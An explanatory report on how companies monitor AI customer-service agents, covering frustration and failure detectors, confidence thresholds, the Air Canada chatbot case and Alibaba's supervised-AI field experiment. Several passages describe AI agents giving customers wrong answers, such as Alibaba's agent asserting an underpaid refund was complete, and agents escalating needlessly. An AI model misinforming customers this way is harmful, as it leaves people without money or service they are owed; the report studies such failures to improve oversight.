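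Google's screen makes a flagged call easier to notice because there are no healthy calls around it. The last step probably takes longer for the caller, who has to wait for another worker to pick up and may have to explain the problem again, but the supervisor is free as soon as she presses the button. UltraCart's second kind of takeover cuts off the AI agent immediately, which saves about five seconds but leaves the caller without an explanation. UltraCart reserves it for cases such as abusive callers and sensitive content.

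A minute's delay is tolerable when an AI agent is repeating a question too often, but it is far too long to stop a $120 payment, so refunds still need approval requests, which GetVocal offers. Cresta also lets an AI agent ask for approval, for example when a customer wants a fee waived. Foroudian's account of Sanas mentions alerts, guidance and takeovers but not approval requests, so buyers in banking or healthcare, two of Sanas's target industries, may want to ask whether it has them.

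## How well software detects a conversation going wrong

Telepathy Labs makes software that books appointments and transfers callers to the right department. To find frustrated customers, the company checked their words against a list of insults, swear words and openly negative terms. Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues (2024), in *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!*, tested that list on 555 real conversations from one week at the company. Every conversation it flagged contained a frustrated customer, but it found only about 1% of the frustrated customers. Most of those it missed never swore. They repeated a request or turned down another unsuitable time, in messages that averaged about three words.

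The researchers also tried the usual alternatives. One was a sentiment classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to sort text into positive and negative. Another method measures only how closely each message resembles the one before, how long the messages are, and how many turns have passed. The newest method gives a large language model the conversation and a written description of frustration, and asks for a yes or a no.

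| Method | Frustrated conversations found (recall) | Flags that were right (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 1% | 100% |
| Sentiment classifier, last message only | 58% | 51% |
| Sentiment classifier, whole conversation | 92% | 34% |
| Repetition, length and similar measures | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-4o, instructions only | 96% | 74% |
| GPT-4o, instructions and two examples | 66% | 92% |

The reported figures imply that about a third of the customers were frustrated, so a flag placed at random would be right about a third of the time. The sentiment classifier did no better than that when given whole conversations, partly because the customer-service software's apologies made a conversation look negative regardless of how the customer felt.

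GPT-4o did far better, and newer models may do better still. But adding two examples to its instructions cut the share of frustrated customers it found from 96% to 66%. A vendor that rewrites a prompt can therefore change which conversations are marked red, even though the display looks the same. GPT-4o was also weak on conversations of three turns or fewer, and every method raised false alarms in long negotiations where a customer kept declining proposed times without being annoyed.

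Three experts labelled the test conversations and often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they had to settle the disputed cases afterwards. If people who read the whole conversation can't agree on whether a customer is frustrated, there is a limit to how accurate any frustration detector can be.

Even a perfect detector would miss the kettle refund, and it would flag customers who are angry about a correct answer, such as a refusal to refund a ticket outside the rules. Frustration is also often a late sign. At Alibaba, where one algorithm escalated chats on signs of frustration or scepticism, Wang and colleagues found that human help was much less effective once the customer's mood had turned negative.

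### Predicting failure from the conversation so far

Software can instead estimate, after each turn, how likely the conversation is to end badly. Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence is Sparse*, tried this on customer-service chats, probably from Intuit, the software company they work for. They counted a chat as failed if it ended with the customer's problem unresolved. The paper doesn't say whether people or AI agents answered the customers.

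The researchers first asked how early the signs of failure appear. Three language models read each failed chat in full and rated every turn from 1 to 5 for how relevant it was to the failure. Only 4.7% of turns averaged 4 or more, and the first such turn in a chat came, on average, 73% of the way through. In a chat of 14 messages like Alibaba's, that would be about the tenth message, with roughly two minutes left. A supervisor who needs a minute to notice, read and take over would have only about a minute left.

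Predicting failure before a conversation ends is harder than explaining it afterwards. A simple model that learned from unfinished chats and their eventual outcomes was at most 69.5% accurate. A second model that also learned which turns mattered and when to raise an alert reached 87.4%. Large language models that estimated the chance of failure after every turn did about as well, with 87.2% for Gemini 3 Pro, 85.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 82.4% for GPT-5.2. On appointment-booking conversations, accuracy fell to 80.8% for the second model and 72.7% for the best of the three language models.

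These are the best figures each method achieved when late alerts carried no penalty. The researchers' model has a setting that lets a company get earlier alerts if it accepts more mistakes. The researchers did not test whether anyone who received an alert could rescue the chat.

Language models are also expensive monitors. GPT-5.2 took about 3.6 seconds and cost two cents per check. Running it after each of 14 messages would cost 28 cents a chat, more than the 20 cents a chat in wages for a supervisor who watches twelve at once. The smaller model took a thirtieth of a second and cost less than a thousandth of a cent per check. But it must be trained on past chats with known outcomes, which a company with a new AI agent doesn't have.

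A problem that shows up late may have started much earlier. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs in which several AI agents worked together on a task. The median error occurred 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but a problem was flagged in only 31%. None of the runs came from customer service, and a language model annotated them, so the percentages may not apply to customer conversations.

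The pattern does fit the kettle chat. The customer wrote "one of them is cracked" several messages before the AI agent proposed to refund both kettles. A second model that compared her words with the proposed refund could flag the contradiction as soon as the AI agent made its mistake, while she was still content. A mood detector could not raise a flag until she noticed the mistake.

### The AI agent's own confidence

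Confidence scores are calibrated if replies scored at 80% are right 80% of the time. A dashboard can work without calibrated scores if wrong replies score lower than right ones, because a threshold can then separate them.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, calculated how much human work a good score saves. Sixteen AI systems answered 750 questions about hospital patients' records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system gave a verdict and stated its confidence as a percentage. Verdicts below a confidence threshold went to human review, and the rest stood as they were. The reliability of the whole arrangement is then

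R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of cases that go through without review, a is the accuracy of those cases, and h is the accuracy of the human review. The researchers had no real reviewers and assumed that h was 90%. They chose each system's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

Working alone, GPT-5.4 was slightly more accurate than Claude Sonnet 5 (right on 72.8% of the cases versus 72.5%), but it needed more human review to reach a reliability of 76%. People would have to review 39.2% of its cases, compared with 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, or 96 more in every thousand.

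The gap comes from how well each system's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, Sonnet 5 was more confident in the right one about 68% of the time and GPT-5.4 about 60%, compared with 50% by chance. The formula implies that unreviewed verdicts were about 84% accurate for Sonnet 5 and 78% for GPT-5.4.

Reviewing cases at random would also raise reliability, since the reviewers are better than the AI. The researchers aimed for 81% reliability when they chose the thresholds, to leave a safety margin. With either system, random review would have had to cover just under half of the cases to reach that level. Selecting cases by confidence therefore required about 19 fewer reviews per hundred cases than random review for Sonnet 5, and about nine fewer for GPT-5.4.

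Across all 16 systems, the same measure of confidence ranged from 56% to 71% and was unrelated to accuracy. Gemini models reported 100% confidence on up to 73% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on only 74.5% of the half of cases where it reported the highest confidence. It used only five different confidence values, so the only threshold that met the target sent every case to a person. For a target of 85%, every system needed people to review more than 90% of its cases.

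Clinical audits are harder than most delivery questions, and an AI agent with simpler work would need less review. But the assumption about reviewers may be too optimistic for a contact centre, because the cases that software sends to people are likely to be difficult, and a supervisor with other chats open has less time for each than a clinician with a file. Chatrath and colleagues make a good case that buyers can't tell how much supervision AI agents will need by comparing their accuracy alone.

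The customer's manner can also affect an AI agent's decision to fetch a person. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) tested AI agents with simulated customers, including one who kept talking after the agent had given its decision. Where escalation was possible, agents handed over 31.2% of this customer's conversations, compared with 3.8% of a neutral customer's. In 152 of the 179 hand-offs, the agent should have ended the conversation another way. In one case, 17 of 20 models passed the customer to a manager when they could have answered from a record they had already looked up. Any signal that treats a long conversation as a failing one could also call in a person unnecessarily.

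### Rules on topics, amounts and missing steps

A rule checks a conversation against something the company has written down. Some rules, such as one that holds every refund above $40, need no language model. Others depend on what a sentence means. *SCOPE* (2026) describes a method that turns a written policy into yes-or-no questions for a language model and then combines the answers with ordinary code. In one example, the first question is whether the customer's case warranted a human, and the second is whether the AI agent's last reply connected the customer with one. The conversation passes only if the two answers match. The instructions for the second question specify that opening a ticket for a human specialist counts, but giving out a phone number doesn't.

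A flag of this kind shows which rule the AI agent broke. But the model can still answer a question wrongly, and rules cover only the failures that somebody anticipated.

Rules in banking and insurance often check for skipped disclosures. These are hard to catch live because nothing appears in the transcript when the AI agent leaves one out. The rule therefore needs a deadline, such as "before the AI agent takes card details". Without one, the software can't be sure the disclosure is missing until the conversation is over, when a supervisor can no longer step in.

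Companies can also put the required step into the AI agent's instructions. Another simulated customer in *PersonaChatBench* kept doubting their own account of the facts, and the AI agent was supposed to check the record. Agents did so in 108 of 126 conversations (86%) where company policy already required the check. In the other conversations, they did so in only 208 of 809 (26%), because they usually accepted whatever the customer had just said. The two groups differed in other ways too, so the policy may not explain the whole gap, but its size suggests that preventing some errors is easier than flagging them.

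### Fifty failures in a thousand conversations

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 conversations go wrong, and a detector catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. The supervisor gets 40 true flags and 95 false ones, so only about 30% of her flags are right. The other 865 conversations stay green, and ten of them are failing. The failure rate among green conversations is about 1.2%, compared with 5% overall, but they still include a fifth of all the failures.

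This detector is right about 895 of 1,000 conversations, an accuracy of 89.5%. Because only 50 of the 1,000 go wrong, software that marked every conversation green would be 95% accurate but catch none of the failures. The 87% accuracy that Baidya and colleagues report is therefore weak evidence of how well their model would do in a contact centre where few chats fail.

Most detectors produce a score, and the company decides how high the score must be before a flag appears. The table shows what happens to the same 1,000 conversations at three settings. The error rates for the strict and loose settings come from GPT-4o's two prompts in the Telepathy Labs test. Using them here assumes that frustration and failure are the same thing.

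| Setting | Failures caught | False alarms | Flags that are right | Failures among the greens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: catches 66%, wrongly flags 3% | 33 | 29 | 53% | 17 of 938 |
| Middle: catches 80%, wrongly flags 10% | 40 | 95 | 30% | 10 of 865 |
| Loose: catches 96%, wrongly flags 17% | 48 | 162 | 23% | 2 of 790 |

Moving from strict to loose catches 15 more failures and adds 133 false alarms, or about nine for each extra failure. On the earlier estimate, a supervisor takes 53 seconds to notice a flag, read the conversation and decide what to do. Nine false alarms would therefore take her about eight minutes, which costs $2.50 at the American median wage. That is worth spending to stop a $60 overpayment, but not to spare a customer one repeated question. This calculation assumes that she has eight minutes to spare and that false alarms don't make her slower to respond to the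 next flag.

An orange band lets a company use two thresholds. Suppose conversations flagged by the strict setting turn red, and those flagged only by the loose setting turn orange. The supervisor then has 62 red conversations, of which 33 are failing, and 148 orange ones, of which 15 are failing. The detector is no more accurate than before, but she can open the reds first, where about half the flags are right, and look at the oranges if she has time. If she treats both colours alike, she has the same 162 false alarms as under the loose setting.

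The clearest evidence tends to come late, so software can also mark a doubtful conversation orange and check it again after the next message, before anyone has to decide whether to take over.

A larger model can check orange conversations before a person does. *Detect, Explain, Escalate* (2025) proposes a small, cheap model that monitors every conversation and calls a larger one only when necessary. At two cents a check, running the larger model once on each of the 148 orange conversations would cost about $3, while running it on all 1,000 conversations after every message would cost $280. The larger model could clear many of the 133 false alarms, but it would also wrongly clear some of the 15 failures, and a company would have to measure how many.

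### The Air Canada chatbot

On 11 November 2022, the day their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot wrongly replied that customers who had "already travelled" could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The reply linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, which ruled out claims after the journey.

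Moffatt booked a flight from Vancouver to Toronto that day and a return flight a few days later, paying a total of C$1,630.36. In a phone call on the first day, an airline employee told Moffatt that the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way. There is no evidence that the employee mentioned whether customers could claim the reduced fare afterwards. Moffatt applied for the reduction on 17 November and learned only later, from Air Canada's staff, that the airline did not allow such claims. On 8 February 2023, 89 days after the chat, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

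Air Canada still refused to pay, arguing that it was not liable for what its chatbot had said. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission". He found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He ordered it to pay C$812.02, which covered C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees.

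As far as the decision shows, nobody was watching this chat on a traffic-light screen, so we can only infer what one would have shown. Moffatt had no reason to be frustrated with an answer that seemed helpful, and a detector that looks for repeated requests or long conversations would probably have found nothing either. A crude sentiment classifier might have reacted to the mention of a death, but a supervisor who opened the chat would have found a polite, fluent reply and no reason to step in unless she knew the fare rules by heart.

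The chatbot's confidence in its answer is unknown because Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked. If it was a scripted program, it may not have had a confidence score. If it was a language model, its score could easily have been high, since the wrong answer was specific and sounded like a real policy.

Software could have caught the error by comparing the chatbot's reply with the airline's policy page before telling the customer that they could claim money back, and holding the reply for approval if the two disagreed. The reply already linked to the right page. If the chatbot used standard answers, Air Canada could have run the comparison once, before any customer asked. The check would depend on the page being correct, so someone at the airline would also have to keep it up to date.

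## Alibaba's field experiment with supervised AI chats

On Taobao in August 2024, every chat that Alibaba's AI agent handled had a human worker responsible for supervising it, unlike the Air Canada chat, which nobody was watching. Alibaba tested this arrangement in a randomised experiment, and Wang and colleagues, one of whom works for the company, analysed the results. The experiment compared supervised AI with human workers who answered the same kinds of question themselves. No customer dealt with an unsupervised AI agent, so the experiment can't show how much worse the chats would have gone without supervisors.

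### How the experiment worked

Taobao had about 38,000 service workers, all remote gig workers. A simple chatbot handled the chats it could, and the workers took the rest. They followed decision trees that set out what to say and do in common cases.

Early in 2024, Alibaba's AI only assisted these workers. It drafted one message summarizing the customer's problem and another proposing a solution, according to *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, an article from the Tuck School of Business, where one of the researchers teaches. The worker could then send the drafts to the customer. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied that earlier system.

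The AI agent that followed in May wrote to customers itself. It handled only chats about standardised problems, which Wang and colleagues call AI-eligible. These made up less than 10% of all chats.

Two algorithms monitored the AI chats alongside the human supervisor. A sentiment monitor scanned the customer's wording for frustration and other negative feelings, and an intention monitor checked whether the customer had moved on to a request the AI agent wasn't built to handle. When either algorithm detected a high risk of failure, it escalated the chat to the supervisor. She could also take over on her own judgement.

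In one chat that Wang and colleagues reproduce, a customer had paid 653 yuan and received a refund of only 598. The AI agent apologised, then said the refund had gone through and there was no problem. A worker took over after the third round of messages, found a service fee that the refund had not covered, and returned the rest. The researchers later had a language model score the customer's mood from 1 (neutral) to 5 (severely negative). No message scored above 2, even after the wrong answer, so a monitor that flagged only clear anger would have missed this chat.

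Alibaba selected 647 workers at random and used their employee numbers to divide them into two groups. The 302 workers in the treatment group supervised the AI agent on AI-eligible chats and answered the rest themselves. The 345 in the control group answered all their chats themselves. The researchers had data for the two weeks before the AI agent started, when neither group worked with it, and for the 17 days after. In total, the workers handled or supervised 680,676 chats.

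The analysis used a method called difference-in-differences. It takes the change in each group from before to after, then subtracts the control group's change from the treatment group's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that average ratings fell from 3.5 to 3.2 in the treatment group and rose from 3.5 to 3.6 in the control group. The estimated effect is then −0.3 − 0.1 = −0.4. In the researchers' version, the outcome Y for worker i on day t is

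Y(i, t) = β × Treat(i, t) + worker(i) + day(t) + controls + error

where Treat is 1 for treatment-group workers once the AI agent had started and 0 otherwise, and β is the effect. The worker and day terms absorb lasting differences between workers and events that affected everyone on the same day. The controls cover the worker's customers and workload on the day before. Alibaba labelled AI-eligible chats in both groups, so the researchers could compare the AI agent's chats with the same kind of chat answered by a person.

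Alibaba also changed how it paid the treatment group. Workers normally earned a rate per chat multiplied by a quality bonus, and supervisors were still paid this way for chats they answered themselves. For AI-eligible chats, they earned the rate per chat whether the AI agent or a person did the work, and Wang and colleagues mention no quality bonus. Supervisors therefore seem to have earned the same whether they left a chat to the AI agent or took it over, and nothing extra for handling a takeover well.

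### Faster chats and lower ratings

| Chats | Duration | Customers who came back within seven days | Rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-eligible | 15% shorter | +2.3 points, not significant | −0.412 |
| Workers' other chats | 2% shorter | +0.2 points, not significant | +0.091 |
| All chats | 3% shorter | +0.3 points, not significant | +0.055, not significant |

The durations here differ a little from those in the paper. Wang and colleagues analysed the logarithm of duration and read their coefficient for AI-eligible chats, −0.168, as a fall of 16.8%. In such a model, a coefficient b multiplies duration by e to the power of b, which here is 0.845, a fall of 15.5%. Reading the coefficient directly as a percentage is a close approximation only when the coefficient is small.

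A drop of 0.412 is large relative to the average rating of 3.57. Only 17% of chats received a rating, but that share was similar in both groups, so a change in who responded is unlikely to explain the drop.

The experiment doesn't establish that the AI agent solved problems as well as people did. Among AI-eligible chats, repeat contacts rose by an estimated 2.3 percentage points. That estimate was not statistically significant, with a margin of error running from a slight fall to a rise of about five points. When Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis by the hour instead of by the day, they found a statistically significant rise of 2.5 points. A rise of two or three points would be small relative to the 43% of customers across all chats who came back about the same problem.

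Surprisingly, ratings rose by 0.091 in the supervisors' other chats, which never involved the AI agent. The researchers think that supervisors had more attention to spare for these chats. When supervisors answered one, they spent about six seconds less looking at other chats and switched away slightly less often. But six seconds is a small change in a chat that lasts more than seven minutes, and pay may also have contributed. If a supervisor's quality bonus depended only on the chats she answered herself, she had a good reason to concentrate on those and neglect the AI agent's.

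The small gain on other chats offset the large loss on AI-eligible chats because the other chats made up about 94% of the total. At a company whose AI agent handled half of all chats, the same two effects would lower the average rating by about 0.16.

### Four ways an AI chat could go

Wang and colleagues then divided the AI agent's chats by what had happened in them. They paired each AI chat with a similar one that a control worker had answered, because a chat that needs rescuing may have been difficult from the start, making an average human-handled chat an unfair comparison. The two chats concerned the same kind of problem and began with similar levels of annoyance and urgency. The customers had similar histories, and the workers had similar past results. This left 11,069 AI chats, each with a human-handled match.

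| What happened in the AI chat | Share of AI chats | Duration | Customers who came back | Rating | Rated chats, both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation: request beyond the AI agent's abilities | 44.1% | 21% longer | +0.4 points, not significant | −0.007, not significant | 1,667 |
| Emotional escalation: customer frustrated or sceptical | 8.6% | 50% longer | +6.0 points | −0.928 | 446 |
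| Worker-initiated: supervisor stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | 10% longer | −3.2 points, weak evidence | −0.524 | 418 |
| No escalation: AI agent finished alone | 35.0% | 48% shorter | −0.6 points, not significant | −0.858 | 1,208 |

Converting the logarithms to percentages correctly makes a bigger difference in this table. The coefficient for chats without escalation is −0.646, which the paper reports as a fall of 64.6%. The correct figure is 48%, so these chats took about half as long as the human-handled chats they were paired with. For emotional escalations, the paper reports a 40.8% increase, but the correct figure is 50%.

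A person had to take over 65% of the AI agent's chats, and all three kinds of takeover made the chat longer than if a worker had answered from the start. All the time saved came from the 35% that the AI agent finished alone. Takeovers also saved the supervisor little writing. After a technical escalation, the supervisor still exchanged 5.5 rounds of messages with the customer, compared with 7.2 rounds in an entire Taobao chat on average.

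Supervision succeeded most clearly in technical escalations, where the intention monitor detected that the AI agent had reached the limit of its abilities and a worker finished the job. Customers waited longer but rated these chats as highly as those a worker had handled throughout. Emotional escalations took about 50% longer, more customers came back, and ratings fell by almost a full point.

### Why angry customers were hard to win back

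Wang and colleagues argue that the sentiment monitor flagged chats too late. Their averages imply that the AI agent and the customer had exchanged roughly seven rounds before an emotional escalation, about as many as in a whole ordinary chat, compared with about three before a technical escalation. Supervisors who stepped in unprompted did so after three or four rounds.

The workers then did less for these customers. They sent an average of 8.9 messages after an emotional escalation and 10.0 after a technical one. A language model graded the chats. By its grades, workers took the initiative, such as by explaining or following up without being asked, in 44% of emotional escalations and 58% of technical ones. They also scored lower in emotional escalations on seeking information and offering concrete solutions, but not on empathy. Two research assistants checked 500 chats for each of these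 measures and agreed with the model's grades more than 90% of the time.

Wang and colleagues favour the explanation that workers put in less effort because they thought the chat was past saving. Lauren Lu, one of the researchers, told Tuck School of Business that workers know how hard it is to turn a bad experience around. She called this learned helplessness, the psychological term for passivity in people who believe nothing they do will make a difference.

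This could well be true, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. Sending one fewer message is unlikely to lower the rating by nearly a full point. Workers also replied about a second more slowly than in technical escalations, but a difference that small could be due to chance. The researchers treat workers' smaller share of the rounds in emotional escalations, 43% against 65% in technical ones, as a sign of low effort. Most of that gap arises because the AI agent had used up so many rounds before the worker came in. A worker who arrives late may also have fewer questions to ask, because the customer has already answered some of them.

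"Learned" doesn't quite fit either. The average supervisor had only about three emotional escalations during the experiment, hardly enough to learn helplessness from the AI agent's failures. But workers had been in the job for about a year on average, and could have grown pessimistic from dealing with their own angry customers. Wang and colleagues inferred workers' beliefs from their behavior and don't report asking them.

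Pay may have made the pessimism worse, but it can't explain the whole difference. A worker paid per chat earns nothing for spending an extra ten minutes with an angry customer, and without a quality bonus she loses no money if that customer leaves one star. If she already expects to fail, she has even less reason to try when success wouldn't earn her more. But supervisors had the same pay rules in technical escalations, where ratings held up. They also took over 12.3% of the AI agent's chats without any prompt, although they would have earned the same by leaving them alone.

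The matching creates a more serious problem. Alibaba randomly assigned workers to groups but not chats to escalation types, which became known only once a chat was under way. Every customer in the emotional group had become frustrated or sceptical, while their matches in the control group had only started out in a similar mood, and many of them probably stayed calm. Some of the frustrated customers would have lost patience with a human worker too, so the gap of 0.928 probably overstates the harm done by the AI agent and the worker's late intervention.

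Selection also weakens the case for early intervention. The researchers note that chats went better when supervisors stepped in before the algorithm did, but supervisors chose those chats themselves and may have picked the ones they could save. The difference in ratings (−0.524 against −0.928) could also be chance, because few customers left ratings. Repeat contacts fell by 3.2 points after worker-initiated takeovers and rose by 6.0 points after emotional escalations, a difference too large to be chance.

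Earlier flags are still a reasonable goal, since a frustrated customer seldom becomes less frustrated while an AI agent repeats itself. Alibaba could measure how much they help by lowering the sentiment monitor's threshold in a random half of AI chats. It would have to compare all chats in the two halves, including those without escalations, because a lower threshold changes which chats get flagged. The experiment would also measure the burden of the extra false alarms.

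### Low ratings without a flag

Most of the chats that the AI agent finished alone would presumably have stayed green on a traffic-light screen, because the algorithms had not flagged them and the supervisor had seen no reason to step in. Customers came back no more often after these chats than after talking to a person. But those who left a rating gave 0.858 points less than customers in the matched human chats, almost as large a gap as for emotional escalations.

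This result is more striking because selection favored the AI agent. Chats in which the customer became angry or asked for something too difficult had mostly moved into the other groups, so the ones left were the agent's best. The human-handled chats paired with them included any trouble that came up, and still got better ratings.

Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to communication style, because the repeat contacts suggest that the AI agent solved the problem about as often. They didn't test this directly. Customers may have rated a chat lower because they suspected they were talking to a machine, or because the chat ended so quickly that they felt brushed off. Some may have received a poor answer and given up, which would lower the rating without leading to another contact.

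Multiplying each group's share of chats by its rating gap and adding the results gives a total loss of about 0.45 points, close to the 0.412 in the main comparison. About two-thirds of this loss comes from chats without any escalation and less than a fifth from emotional escalations. Even if supervisors had eliminated the loss from emotional escalations, AI-eligible chats would still have had clearly lower ratings.

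More supervision is a poor way to fix the AI agent's writing style, because a supervisor can't take over every chat that reads a little coldly, and a sentiment signal sensitive enough to detect mild disappointment would flag far too many chats. The company would do better to change how the agent writes and then compare the ratings of the old and new versions. With a dashboard that shows only the share of green chats, the company wouldn't see that the change is needed.

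### About three chats at a time

Workers had an average of 3.14 chats open at once, and the researchers found no difference between the two groups. Alibaba's routing software went on assigning chats as it had before the AI agent was introduced. The experiment therefore can't show whether one person can supervise dozens of chats.

The experiment also involved much less supervision than its size suggests. The 302 workers supervised 11,507 AI chats in 17 days, or about 38 each. That is two or three per working day, while a worker handled about 45 chats a day in total. If 6% of chats go to the AI agent, a worker with three chats open has at least one AI chat only about a sixth of the time, so most of the time these workers had no AI chats to supervise.

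This could bias the results in either direction. A supervisor with a single AI chat can follow it closely, so someone with 36 would probably notice trouble later. But Alibaba's supervisors also had their own customers to answer, and may have forgotten about the AI agent until an alert appeared. Someone who only supervised would at least be watching the AI chats. Experiments on live chat have tested how workers cope with more open conversations, but those workers were answering customers, not supervising software.

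The unchanged workload also matters for the higher ratings in the workers' other chats. Alibaba did not fill the supervisors' spare time with extra chats. A company that buys an AI agent to cut staff would use up that time immediately and might lose the higher ratings.

### Evidence from newer AI agents

Alibaba's AI agent dates from 2024, and the language models behind such systems have improved a lot since then. A newer agent would presumably need a person in far fewer than 65% of its chats. Field results published in 2026 suggest the same, although none come from an experiment like Alibaba's.

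The closest system is at T-Tech, a Russian financial technology company. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes how one worker supervises several sessions and is interrupted only when the software's confidence is low. The company first recorded what its workers did on screen and trained a model to predict their next step. Workers then accepted or corrected the model's suggestions, and the company trained a second model, the critic, on their decisions. Before the AI sends a message or closes a session, the critic estimates whether a worker would accept the step. If the critic's score is too low, a worker takes over. The AI can then resume from where the worker stopped, which Alibaba's system did not allow.

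In a randomised test with about 15,000 customers in each group, the system completed 45% of sessions without a person. Workers' time per customer fell by 39%, from 227 to 139 seconds. Workers who didn't know which system had handled a session judged the solutions in both groups about equally correct. But the main outcomes were correctness and time, not customer ratings, where Alibaba's AI agent did worst. Tone may have been a weak point here as well, because when the AI was still making suggestions, workers accepted about 87% of its clicks but only 51% of its messages to customers.

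Borovkov and colleagues also compared requiring a person to approve the last step of every session with letting the software finish alone when the critic's score was high enough. Dropping the mandatory approval cut the workers' time from 188 to 150 seconds per customer, with no significant change in correctness. (The paper calls this a 25% reduction, but its own figures give 20%.) The final approvals apparently took a lot of time and caught few errors. This result provides little evidence about approvals for rare, costly actions such as large refunds.

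Another T-Tech team replaced an older scripted bot with an AI agent for questions about the company's referral programme. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of conversations closed without a person rose from 63.3% to 80.8%, while the share of customers who came back within 48 hours fell from 34.1% to 28.9%. Professional reviewers found a critical error in 0.7% of the AI agent's conversations that they checked. In a separate review, 9.3% of its conversations contained a mistake of some kind. A customer might well accept such a mistake without complaint, and the conversation would then stay green. The test compared the AI agent with a worse bot, not with people, so it can't show whether the rating gap at Alibaba would persist.

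Nubank, a Latin American digital bank with more than 100 million customers, does compare its AI agents with people. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) uses the net promoter score, the percentage of enthusiastic customers minus the percentage of unhappy ones. In four of five areas, including questions about credit limits and card deliveries, the AI agents scored one to ten points below expert human staff. The gap was larger in the fifth, debt management, where customers are more likely to be under strain.

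The card-delivery agent scored 37 points higher than earlier versions but still ten points below the human experts. If the experts' score stayed the same, the earlier gap was about 47 points, and the improvements closed most of it. The ten-point gap may understate how far the AI trails the experts, because it passes conversations to people when its confidence is low, which leaves them with harder cases. Gupta and colleagues note that a company can improve satisfaction by sending difficult cases and frustrated customers straight to humans.

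These results suggest that Alibaba's takeover rate is out of date. The experiment's finding about angry customers could easily remain true as the technology changes, because it depends on how people behave after software has annoyed them. No later trial has repeated the test.

### Specialised supervisors or mixed jobs

Wang and colleagues see a trade-off between two ways of organising the work. Under specialisation, some workers only supervise the AI agent and others only answer customers. Specialist supervisors might notice customers' frustration sooner and be more willing to step in, but they would gradually lose touch with ordinary customer problems. They would also spend their days dealing with customers the AI agent had already failed to help. In a mixed job, like the one at Alibaba, each worker does both. Workers keep their skills and may serve their other customers better, but they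 may notice trouble in the AI agent's chats too late.

Only the mixed job has been tested in an experiment. The benefits and drawbacks of specialisation are reasonable guesses, and nobody knows whether specialists would step in sooner.

The emotional strain is easier to estimate. Alibaba's 302 supervisors had about 57 emotional escalations a day in total, or roughly one each every five days. If ten specialists had supervised all the AI chats instead, each would have had nearly six a day. Lu told Tuck School of Business that hardly anyone would want to face upset customers all day. She suggests giving such workers more training, incentives and recognition. A bonus for chats that end well after a takeover would be an obvious start, since Alibaba's pay rules apparently didn't include one.

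The choice also depends on how many chats go to the AI agent. When 6% of chats go to it, mixing the two jobs has little downside, because a supervisor can follow one AI chat in between her own. Someone supervising dozens of AI chats would have no time for her own customers, so a company that adopts Exotel's claimed ratio is choosing specialisation. It can't then expect the higher ratings that Alibaba's workers earned in their other chats. It could limit the loss of skills and the strain by rotating people, for example between two hours of supervising and two hours of answering customers, though Wang and colleagues didn't test such a schedule.

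## People who handle several conversations at once

Alibaba's supervisors had about three chats open at a time and were answering most of those customers themselves. Evidence on larger numbers must come from similar jobs. Chat workers type to several customers at once. In experiments at Kyoto University, an operator monitored up to three talking machines and spoke through one of them when its conversation faltered.

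### Chat workers

Customers in a chat need time to read, think and type, and companies have workers serve other customers during those gaps. Goes, Ilk and colleagues (2017), in *When More Is Less*, examined the effect at an S&P 500 service company. They combined server logs of workers' multitasking with chat transcripts and customer surveys. When workers had more chats open, customers waited longer for replies and were less likely to get their problem solved, and both of these effects lowered satisfaction. Customers couldn't see how many others the worker was serving, so they weren't simply objecting to sharing the worker's attention.

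Longer waits are expected because a worker can type to only one customer at a time. The fall in solved problems matters more for supervision. Goes and colleagues had predicted it, reasoning that interruptions make it harder for a worker to find her place again. A supervisor of AI chats moves between conversations all day, so she could have the same trouble.

*Emotional Load in Service Systems* (Altman, 2021), a doctoral thesis, analysed 141,654 chats at a transport company where each worker served up to three customers at once. Chats lasted 11.7 minutes on average. *Do Customer Emotions Affect Agent Speed?* (Altman, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2020), the journal version of the same study, estimated that each additional customer slowed a worker's replies by nearly 8%. Altman compared replies within the same conversation, which largely rules out harder cases as the reason busy workers were slower.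 The thesis implies an average response time of about 68 seconds, so each additional customer adds roughly five seconds per reply, or half a minute over a whole chat.

### When another chat stops helping

Half a minute is a small price for serving another customer. If each additional customer lengthens every chat by 7.7%, then a worker with n customers serves

n ÷ 1.077^(n − 1)

times as many per hour as a worker with one. That is 1.9 times as many with two customers and 2.6 times with three. The real gain is probably a little larger, because the time customers spend typing doesn't grow in the same way.

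The formula peaks at 13 or 14 chats, where the worker would serve only about five times as many customers as with one. But nobody in Altman's data handled more than three at once, and the slowdown could easily become steeper long before 13. His data can't show where adding chats begins to reduce the number of customers served.

*Does Multitasking Improve Performance?*, a study of doctors in a busy hospital emergency department, found that as doctors took on more patients at once, the total time they needed to discharge a given number of patients first fell and then rose. A doctor can see someone else while waiting for a blood test, much as a chat worker can help another customer while the first one types. Once those gaps are full, another patient presumably adds only interruptions.

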